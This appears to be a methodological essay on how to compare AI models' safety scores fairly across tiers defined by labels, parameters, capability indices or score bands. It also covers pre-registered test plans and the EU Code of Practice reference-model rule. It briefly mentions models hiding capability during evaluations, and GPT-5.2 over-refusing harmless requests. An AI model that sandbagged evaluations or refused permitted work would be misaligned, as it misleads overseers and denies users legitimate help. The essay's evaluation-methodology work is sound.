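About 94 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs worked and 66 per cent were also secure, which makes a gap of 28 points.

The study contains 11 pairs of a flagship and a compact model. De Moura and colleagues compared each pair once on single attempts and once on 50 attempts per task, where one success was enough. Of these 22 comparisons, 13 showed no significant difference. In eight of the other nine, the compact model had the wider gap.

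Counting 22 tests overstates the evidence, because they cover only 11 pairs of models, each compared on two measures. The compact model had a significantly wider gap on at least one measure in six pairs, and the flagship did in one. The other four pairs showed no significant difference on either measure. Only two of the nine significant differences would remain significant after a strict correction for 22 tests.

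The differences between compact models and their flagships are also small, with the compact models' gaps on single attempts averaging 2 points wider. Among the developers' newest flagships, the gap ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's compact GPT-5.6 Luna, at about 19 points, did better on this measure than Google's flagship. The difference between generations can be just as large. The gap for OpenAI's flagships fell from 30 points with GPT-4o to 13 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

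Model age may explain the one significant result against a flagship. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a narrower gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro on single attempts, but it came out six months later. A tester who compares a developer's latest flagship with its latest compact model holds the developer constant, but the two models may come from different generations.

The gap can also hide a difference in security, because programs that don't work don't add to the gap. Z.ai's GLM 4.7 Flash had almost the same gap as GLM 4.7, but only because it produced less working code and less secure code by similar amounts. DeepSeek V4 Flash produced nearly as much working code as V4 Pro, but less of it was secure, which is closer to a true safety difference at equal capability.

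DeepSeek's compact V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, more than the 230 billion in MiniMax's flagship M2.5. Researchers can use the labels "flagship" and "compact" to test whether one company's smaller model is riskier than its larger one, but two companies' compact models are not necessarily comparable.

### Parameters and training compute

A tier can also be defined by parameter count, which looks more objective than a label. One medical study suggests that smaller models score higher on safety. In *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations*, Zolfaghari (2026) put 300 questions about children's health to three open-weight models. Half came from real patients, and an AI model wrote the other half to imitate anxious parents. A program scored the caution of each answer from 0 to 15, giving credit, for example, for recommending a doctor and for not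 giving a diagnosis or a dose. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 10.36, while Llama-3.3-70B, with almost nine times as many parameters, averaged 9.70. Zolfaghari calls this a "scale paradox".

The paradox comes from failed requests. The hosting service rejected 24 of the 300 requests to the larger model because of traffic limits, and Zolfaghari scored each one 0. Without them, the larger model's average is 9.70 × 300 ÷ 276 = 10.54, slightly higher than the smaller model's. The paper states that excluding the failures leaves its conclusions unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic.

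The failures also made the larger model look less consistent. Without them, its standard deviation falls from 3.17 to about 1.4, the same as the smaller model's, and the share of its answers that recommend a doctor rises from 91 to 99 per cent. The remaining difference of 0.18 points between the averages is within the margin of error. The test was unlikely to show a large difference anyway, because an answer that avoids a diagnosis, recommends a doctor and gives no dose scores 10, and 10 was the median for all three models.

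Lumen-bench has a better spread of sizes from one developer. Alibaba's four Qwen3 models had these harmful-action rates:

| Parameters | Harmful-action rate |
|---|---|
| 8 billion | 42% |
| 14 billion | 46% |
| 32 billion | 33% |
| 235 billion | 15% |

Among Qwen3 models with at least 14 billion parameters, larger ones did better, but moving to the next generation helped much more. Qwen3.5-9B had a rate of 2.5 per cent, one sixth that of the largest Qwen3 model, with about one twenty-sixth as many parameters.

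"Parameter count" can also mean two different numbers, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token, while Qwen3.5-27B uses all of its 27 billion. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is therefore the larger model by total parameters but the smaller one by parameters used per token.

*Training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model, takes account of the amount of data as well as the size. A common estimate for a model that uses all of its parameters is:

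training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Testers can rarely do this calculation for flagship models, because the developers of most closed models publish neither number. Both numbers would help rivals work out what a model cost and how its developer built it. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld GPT-4's size and training compute in 2023. Releasing an open-weight model reveals its size, but the developer may still keep the amount of training data secret. Even exact figures would be a rough guide to capability, since newer training methods produce more capable models with the same compute.

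### Capability indices

A capability index measures capability instead of inferring it from price or size, and it can show that models with very different labels are similarly capable. On CAISI's index, for example, DeepSeek's flagship V4 Pro has only about 1.3 times the odds of solving a given task that OpenAI's compact GPT-5.4 mini has. Google's middle model, Neon, scores about the same as its flagship, Carbon, on the Artificial Analysis index.

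Tier boundaries on an index go out of date quickly. GPT-5 came out about 14 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scores 20 points higher on the Epoch index, a gain of roughly 1.5 points a month. If a tester had defined the top tier in August 2025 as 145 to 155 points, centered on GPT-5's 150, the best new models would have passed the upper limit within three or four months at that pace. A product line can improve just as fast. OpenAI's Terra matched September's flagship on one benchmark within about two months.

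The tester can raise the boundaries as the best models improve, but then a model drops to a lower tier without changing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the most capable models of mid-2024, and a year later it would have been two ten-point tiers below GPT-5. Comparing its safety score with those of models in its new tier would hold capability fixed, but most of those models would be newer and smaller, and their developers would have had another year of safety research to draw on.

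An index tier predicts some safety scores better than others. Models in a narrow index tier should score alike on tests of dangerous knowledge, where scores closely follow capability. They can score far apart on tests of blackmail, leaks or jailbreaks, where scores follow capability less closely.

### Score bands are not tiers

Some researchers use the word "tier" for groups formed from the safety scores themselves. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) gave 11 models 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects and had three AI judges rate the harm in each answer. Its main measure, the average harm over the worst 5 per cent of prompts, ran from 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.4 for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama model in the test. Some models' scores were too close to tell apart, so the paper grouped the models into "risk tiers", placing two models in different tiers only if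 their confidence intervals did not overlap.

These groups are score bands, which suit a buyer well. Abhishek and colleagues suggest that an organisation could exclude the high-risk band and treat models within a band as interchangeable unless it has other reasons to choose between them. This keeps the buyer from reading too much into small score differences.

Using score bands as model tiers, however, is circular, because it holds safety fixed while the tester is trying to compare it. Suppose developer X's flagship has a harmful-action rate of 2 per cent and its compact model 6 per cent, while developer Y's have 6 and 10 per cent. X is 4 points safer in both tiers. If the tester instead sorts the four models into bands of below 4 per cent, 4 to 8 per cent and above 8 per cent, the only band with models from both developers contains X's compact model and Y's flagship. Both have a rate of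 6 per cent, so the difference between the developers disappears.

Because score bands are defined by the same scores they are used to predict, they also look like excellent predictors. If a tester gave each model a random score from a bell curve and split the models at the median, whether a model was in the upper or lower half would account for about 64 per cent of the variation in scores, even though the scores were meaningless.

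Bands can also differ from one risk to another. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit from the Shanghai AI Laboratory that runs more than 20 safety benchmarks. In its tests of severe risks, no model led in every category, and Kimi-K2-Thinking came last on manipulation. The paper also reports that "lower-tier models" led in some categories. The phrase probably refers to overall results and not to size or price, since the paper contrasts these models with "top-ranking" ones. If so, the finding is that results on one risk poorly predict results on another, and it is not evidence that compact models can be safer than flagships.

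### Developer, generation or tier

Lumen-bench has enough models for a rough comparison of developer and price tier as predictors. Excluding the three developers with only one model each leaves 27 models from six developers. Developer accounts for 44 per cent of the variation in these models' rank by harmful-action rate, and price tier accounts for 22 per cent. Sorting models into six developers explains more variation by chance than sorting them into four price tiers, but developer is still the better predictor after correcting for this, at 31 per cent compared with 12 per cent.

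SHARP's ranking shows a similar pattern. Four developers have two models each, and each developer's models are within two places of each other. That would happen in fewer than 2 per cent of random orderings. The three AI judges came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose models took six of the top seven places, so some of the clustering may come from the judges' preferences. But the secure-code study, which used no AI judges, also found larger differences between developers than between tiers, as did the decoy study. The 2026 audit found substantial differences between developers even after adjusting for capability.

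Generation may matter more than either. All four Qwen3.5 models in Lumen-bench had harmful-action rates of 2.5 per cent or less, and all four Qwen3 models had rates of 15 per cent or more. Treating the two generations as separate developers raises the share that developer explains from 44 to 75 per cent. But the idea for that split came from the scores, so the higher figure is somewhat circular, as tiers defined by score bands are.

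Tier still seems to make a difference once the developer is fixed. These are the harmful-action rates of Lumen-bench's closed models, paired by family:

| Developer | More expensive model | Rate | Cheaper model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 0.00% | GPT-5-mini | 0.05% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 1.50% | GPT-4.1-mini | 6.36% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.00% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.31% |
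| Maritaca AI | Sabiá-4 | 1.22% | Sabiazinho-4 | 6.03% |

The more expensive model did better in all four pairs, by up to 5 points. This pattern is less consistent among open-weight models. Mistral's large model had a rate of 8.4 per cent and its small one 8.0, and Llama-3.3-70B did slightly worse than Llama-3.1-8B. A difference of about 5 points between one company's flagship and another's compact model could therefore come from tier alone, but a difference of 30 points is more likely to come from the developer or the model generation.

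These studies contain several well-measured exceptions, which is enough to show that a higher tier does not guarantee a better score. Estimating how often the higher tier does better would require many more pairs. The decoy study has only three, and even if the frontier model had done better in all of them, chance alone would produce three results in the same direction one time in four. In the secure-code study, the compact model had the wider gap in 8 of 11 pairs on single attempts, and chance alone would give a split at least that uneven 23 per cent of the time. Only a split of 10 to 1 or 11 to 0 would have met the usual 5 per cent standard.

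Running more test cases does not make up for having few models in a tier. Bonás and colleagues ran 194,400 trials, enough to measure each model's rate very precisely, but their premium tier still contains only six models. Among the 27 models compared above, chance would produce differences as large as those observed about one time in eight for tiers and one time in 24 for developers. Both probabilities are probably too low, because they treat models from the same family as independent. Eight of the 27 are Qwen models, and including only the newer four would have made Alibaba look like one of the safest developers.

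## How to fix the tier before testing and report the result

A tester who defines the tiers after seeing the scores can often change the ranking. In the decoy study, for example, moving GPT-4.1 up one tier reverses the order of the top two tiers. Testers should therefore decide before the test on everything that could affect the ranking, publish those decisions, and check afterwards how much each one mattered.

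### The question and the tier

The tester should first write down the question, because it determines whether to fix the tier. Attributing a difference in scores to a cause requires a fixed tier. If the goal is to help a buyer choose a model, the models to test are those on the buyer's shortlist, whatever their tiers. A tester measuring a trend should state whether it follows a product name or a level of capability.

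If the question requires a tier, the tester chooses how to measure it. A capability index is usually best for attribution, if it covers the skills the safety test requires. Prices are easier to check but follow capability only loosely, and vendors' labels did not match the safety order of Anand and Chattaraj's eight models.

The plan should name the source and date of the measure, because both prices and indices change. For instance, Google's price for Gemini 4 Carbon was due to double on 1 December. Bonás and colleagues worked from archived prices, which lets readers reconstruct their tiers. Where possible, cut-offs should fall in gaps between models, so that a small revision to the index does not move a model into another tier.

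### The roster and its settings

The roster should give the exact version of each model, the service that ran it, the reasoning effort, the tools, the outer safeguards and the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's request. A product name alone is not enough to identify the system tested. Names that end in "latest" are a particular problem because they point to whatever version the developer currently offers.

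Even careful testers can record answers from the wrong model, and saving the version name returned with each response makes such errors easier to find. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six large models on four safety benchmarks. He later found that 2,000 of the answers he had recorded for Gemini 3 Pro, all from a sycophancy test, came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. An early post about the project, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, had given Gemini the worst sycophancy result of the six models, with only 6 per cent of its answers resisting the user's opinion. Gringras removed the 2,000 answers and was left with no sycophancy result for Gemini 3 Pro.

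Many studies omit basic details. Gringras cites an audit, *Frontier Lag*, which found that only 18.4 per cent of 4,766 papers gave the date of their tests. The audit comes with a reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI, though it applies only to what researchers chose to report.

### Minimum skill and equal budgets

A model that can't do the work will look safe, so the plan should include a minimum success rate on the benign control, such as 80 per cent, and testers should rank only the models that reach it. A tester who sets the minimum after seeing the results could place it just above a rival's. The benign control also needs enough tasks to keep the margin of error small. With 200 tasks and a success rate near 80 per cent, the margin is about 5.5 points either way.

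Testers should run every model on the same cases, with the same number of attempts per case. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of acting harmfully on each attempt. Its harmful-action rate is 1 per cent with one attempt per case, but about 39 per cent if the tester allows 50 attempts and counts a case as harmful when any attempt is harmful.

Limits on answer length are harder to equalise because the same limit can restrict one model and not another. In part of Gringras's study, 42 per cent of Gemini's final answers were at least 1,000 tokens long, close to the limit of 1,024, compared with 2 per cent of GPT-5.2's. The limit should be high enough that no model reaches it often. According to the early post, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes once got different results from running the same mathematics test on the same model, and traced the differences to token limits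 and to how their software extracted the answers.

The number of cases depends on the smallest difference the tester wants to detect. The tester needs about 600 cases per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between harmful-action rates of 5 and 2 per cent, and about 1,150 for rates of 4 and 2 per cent.

The plan also has to specify how to treat unusable responses, which are more common among weaker models. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, the capability-adjusted correlation between the agent-hijacking test and a test of misaligned behaviour was 0.28 with unusable responses left out, 0.26 with them counted as safe and 0.40 with them counted as successful attacks. The choice changed the size of the correlation but not their conclusions.

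### Publishing the plan

The tester should then post the plan on a public registry that records the date, so that readers can check that the decisions came before the scores. Gringras used one such registry, the Open Science Framework. Registration also makes failed predictions hard to hide. Gringras predicted that the software wrapped around a model would not affect its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but one kind of wrapper lowered the average score by 19 points.

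The plan should state how large a difference would matter in practice, because a large enough test can detect trivial differences. Gringras set this threshold at two percentage points. One of his configurations lowered safety scores by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but below the threshold, so he treated it as equivalent to the configuration he compared it with.

A tester can still change a registered plan if they report the change, so that readers can judge whether it was reasonable. Gringras found that the questions he had registered as a sycophancy test were actually factual questions about AI. He replaced them, registered an addendum and kept the old questions as a control.

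Here is a short plan for an invented test of office agents from five developers:

| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Which developer's training produces the lowest harmful-action rate in a flagship model? |
| Flagship tier | A score of 148 or more on a named capability index, as published on 1 December |
| Roster | Each developer's highest-scoring model on that date, by exact version |
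| Settings | High reasoning effort, one system prompt, the same email and file tools, no separate blocking programs |
| Benign control | 200 tasks, with a minimum success rate of 80 per cent |
| Test budget | 1,000 harmful cases, one attempt each, at most 16,000 output tokens per attempt |
| Unusable responses | Leave out; count as safe in a second analysis |
| Difference that matters | 2 percentage points |
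| Further analyses | Tier cut-offs of 145 and 151; each developer left out in turn |

### Testing and repeating the analysis

The tester should run all the models over the same period and in mixed order, so that a software fault or a change in an online service is less likely to affect only one of them.

The tester then repeats the analysis with the other cut-offs, rosters and treatments of unusable responses in the plan. Three cut-offs, two treatments and six rosters (the full one and five that each leave out one developer) give 36 versions of the result. If a developer comes first in every version that includes it, its lead does not depend on these choices. If the lead disappears when the cut-off moves by three points, the tester should report that. The tester needs to run new tests only if a lower cut-off adds models that have not yet been tested.

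Leaving out a developer doesn't change a direct comparison between two others, but it can change an average or a capability adjustment. When Gringras left out Claude Opus 4.6, the 0.8-point effect shrank to 0.5 points and was no longer statistically significant, but his main finding held.

### Missing models and new releases

If a developer has no model in the tier, the report should leave that developer out of the ranking and say why. Moving its nearest model up a tier would bring back the mismatch the tier was meant to prevent. The tester can still report that model's result without a rank. An older flagship from the same developer may match the others in capability, but then the comparison mixes generations. The report should also explain any model it leaves out for practical reasons. Gringras used GPT-5.2, for example, because OpenAI offered GPT-5.3 only through its coding app.

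If a new model comes out during testing, the tester should finish the original roster and report the results with the roster's date. Swapping in the new model would give its developer an advantage unrelated to tier. The tester can cover the new model in a supplement, using the same cases and settings. Retesting one of the original models at the same time shows whether anything else has changed.

Providers can also withdraw models during a test, as happened with Grok-3 and Grok-4 while researchers were working on *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak test in African languages. The paper reports only the results they already had. A ranking that includes a partly tested model should use only the cases that every model completed. In Gringras's study, for example, Gemini 3 Pro has the highest average, 89.6 per cent compared with 85.2 per cent for Opus 4.6, but its average leaves out sycophancy, on which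 every model did badly. Going by the published figures, Opus averages about 94 per cent on the three benchmarks that both completed.

### A filled-in report

The invented test might produce these results:

| Developer | Tier | Capability index | Benign completion | Harmful-action rate (95% interval) | Usable cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Flagship | 156 | 96% | 2.1% (1.4–3.2) | 1,000 |
| Q | Flagship | 151 | 94% | 4.8% (3.6–6.3) | 1,000 |
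| R | Flagship | 149 | 91% | 5.5% (4.2–7.1) | 1,000 |
| S | Flagship, not ranked | 150 | 62% | 0.9% (0.5–1.8) | 880 |
| T | Below the tier, not ranked | 138 | 88% | 3.0% (2.1–4.3) | 1,000 |

The table supports this sentence: "On this test, P's flagship model acted harmfully less often than the flagship models of Q and R." P's lead over Q is 2.7 points, with a margin of error of 1.6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although the true lead may be smaller than the two points the plan treats as important. Q and R are too close to rank. Raising the cut-off to 151 excludes R, and P still leads Q. Lowering it to 145 changes nothing, because none of the five models scores between 145 and 148.

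The result does not support the claim that Developer S trains the safest models. S has the lowest harmful-action rate, but its model failed more than a third of the harmless tasks, so it may have been unable to do much of the harm. Even if the model had done better on the benign control, one test of one model would be weak evidence about S's other models.

T's model had a harmful-action rate 1.8 points lower than Q's, but it also scored 13 points lower on the capability index. If the harmful-action rate on this test rises by more than about 0.14 points for each point of capability, the difference in capability accounts for T's whole advantage. Readers learn more from this break-even value, printed beside the table, than from T's rank.

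### Different rankings within one tier

Even when the tier is fixed, a ranking can change with the benchmark and with the *scaffold*, the software that passes questions to a model and handles its answers. Gringras tested six large general-purpose models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Their labels put them in one tier, though they are probably not equally capable. He planned the main study in advance and collected 62,808 answers. He analysed 60,112 after removing any that were empty, came from the wrong model or otherwise broke his rules.

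Each model answered the questions in four configurations. In the simplest, it received the question directly. In the second, called ReAct, it could reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent configuration, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, and the first copy could then revise it. In map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered each part separately and combined the results. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the safety scores were 75.9 per cent for direct questions, 75.1 per cent for ReAct, 75.0 per cent for multi-agent and 68.6 per cent for map-reduce.

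The drop under map-reduce was very uneven. These are the averages for the five models with results on all four benchmarks:

| Model | Direct question | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 66.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 55.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | 67.9% |

Llama 4 comes last with direct questions, 18 points behind Opus. Under map-reduce it comes second, and its gap with Opus is small enough to be due to chance.

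Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions, Opus recovered 91 per cent of what it had lost, GPT-5.2 recovered 40 per cent and Llama 4 recovered nothing. Much of the change therefore seems to come from how the scaffold presented the test, and it does not mean that map-reduce made Opus more inclined to behave badly. A firm that ran these models through the same software would still get the worse answers.

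A tester can reverse the ranking of two models by choosing a different benchmark, even when the configuration stays the same. With direct questions, GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy in 42.5 per cent of cases and Llama 4 in 11 per cent. Another benchmark measures whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that look harmful. Going by the published averages, Llama 4 scored about 82 per cent on it and GPT-5.2 about 55 per cent, because GPT-5.2 refused more than half of the harmless requests.

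Gringras emphasises that the benchmark explains 15.1 per cent of the variation in the results and the scaffold only 0.5 per cent. Most of that contrast has little to do with rankings, since a benchmark that is harder for every model lowers all the scores without changing their order. The following figures are more relevant:

| Source of variation between models | Share of all variation |
|---|---|
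| Differences that hold across benchmarks and scaffolds | 1.5% |
| Differences that depend on the benchmark | 1.9% |
| Differences that depend on the scaffold | 0.5% |

Most of the difference between these models changes with the test conditions. The rest of the variation in scores is mostly between individual answers. Gringras also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably an overall average would separate the models on other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind. The estimate was 0.25, but with only five models the 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to tell whether an overall safety ranking of these models is meaningful, and he advises against using one to decide whether to deploy a model.

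The answer format matters too. In a smaller experiment with five of the models, open-ended versions of the sycophancy questions produced scores 20 points higher on average than multiple-choice versions. GPT-5.2 led in multiple choice and Opus in the open-ended version. This reversal is uncertain because the experiment used only 70 sycophancy questions, and Opus was already ahead on the main study's 500 multiple-choice questions. The two versions also used different grading methods.

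Gringras built most of his testing software with Opus 4.6, which may have given that model an advantage. Without Opus, the average loss under map-reduce falls from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear. He tested no compact models, so the study cannot show whether the scaffold or the tier matters more. It does give testers good reason to fix the scaffold and answer format in the plan, use more than one of each if they can, and report every benchmark separately.

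### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

European regulation contains a rule that resembles a model tier. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers *systemic risks* from the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of human control over a model. A developer that signs up must assess these risks before releasing a model and must normally let independent experts test it.

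The developer can skip the independent testing for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. The developer may then also be exempt from publishing summaries of its safety framework and its report on the model, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The appendices, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, set the conditions for a reference model. It must have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. Under the Code, developers are assumed to know enough about their own models. To use another company's model, the developer needs all the information that a full assessment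 would require, including the model's parameters, so a rival's closed flagship will rarely qualify.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark of general capability or of capability specific to the risk, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
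3. No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards, and no other reasonable ground, suggests a material increase in risk.

The capability condition applies to each benchmark separately. Suppose the reference model scores 80 on general capability, 60 on hacking and 55 on biology, while the new model scores 78, 59 and 57. The new model has a slightly lower average but scores higher on biology. The developer can't rely on the reference model's assessment of biological risk for the new model without showing that the two extra points make no material difference. The developer also has to leave a safety margin for measurement error and missing information.

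As with a tier, the developer has to establish how capable the two models are before applying a conclusion about one to the other. But the rule sets only an upper limit on the second model's capability, with no minimum. A compact model that scores 30 points below the reference model meets the capability condition, although no tester would put the two in the same tier. This makes sense for the risks in the chapter, since a weaker model can usually give an attacker less help, but such a wide gap in capability would make the rule a poor way to compare developers. The third condition partly addresses this by requiring the developer to also consider the model's tendencies and safeguards.

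If a reference model stops qualifying, the Code gives the developer six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. A tester could set a similar deadline for tiers, after which a ranking expires unless someone has checked the index again.

One weakness of the rule is that developers run the capability tests themselves and benefit if the new model scores low. To prevent underestimates, the Code requires up-to-date methods for drawing out a model's full capability, including any it may be hiding. But a developer that qualifies is excused from the independent testing that would be most likely to catch an underestimate.

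### Cost, gaming and false precision

The procedure costs more than running a benchmark once. At GPT-6.2 Astra's November prices, a simple chat test of 1,000 cases, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, would cost $56. Agents can use fifty times as many tokens, which would raise the cost to $2,800 per model. Staff time probably costs more than the tokens in either case. The EU Code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations of systemic risk.

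Most of the extra steps add little to the work of testing. Writing and registering a plan might take a day or two, repeating the analysis uses the same answers, and the benign control adds 200 tasks to the 1,000 already in the invented test. Gringras carried out his study during a master's degree, though with substantial help from AI tools. A tester who can't do everything should reduce the number of models before dropping the benign control, because a ranking that counts inability as restraint is worse than one that covers fewer models.

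Gaming is harder to prevent. Yu and colleagues warn that fixed metrics encourage people to aim for the metric, and a published cut-off is an obvious target. A developer could change a price or a label to move a model into a tier where it looks better, and a tester who favours one model could choose a cut-off that excludes its strongest rival. Registering the plan stops the tester from choosing a cut-off after seeing the scores, but the tester could still base the choice on earlier results from similar tests. Trying several cut-offs reduces what either the developer or the tester can gain by gaming. The tester can also keep the registered plan private until the test is over, so that developers have no time to react. A developer can still avoid a tier where it expects to do badly by not selling a model in it.

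The third objection is that a neat table makes results look more certain than the data justify. Tiers are often too small for firm conclusions. Bonás and colleagues compared how often models acted harmfully in English and in four other languages within each price tier. With so few models in each tier, no difference was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In the most expensive tier, so many models tied near zero that the test was almost uninformative. They therefore present these results as descriptive.

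Testers can avoid some false precision by reporting intervals and leaving close results unranked. But an interval such as P's 1.4 to 3.2 per cent covers only sampling variation among similar cases run with the same settings. A different scaffold or answer format could move the rate well outside it. Rerunning part of the test under a second configuration would show the real uncertainty better than adding another thousand cases.
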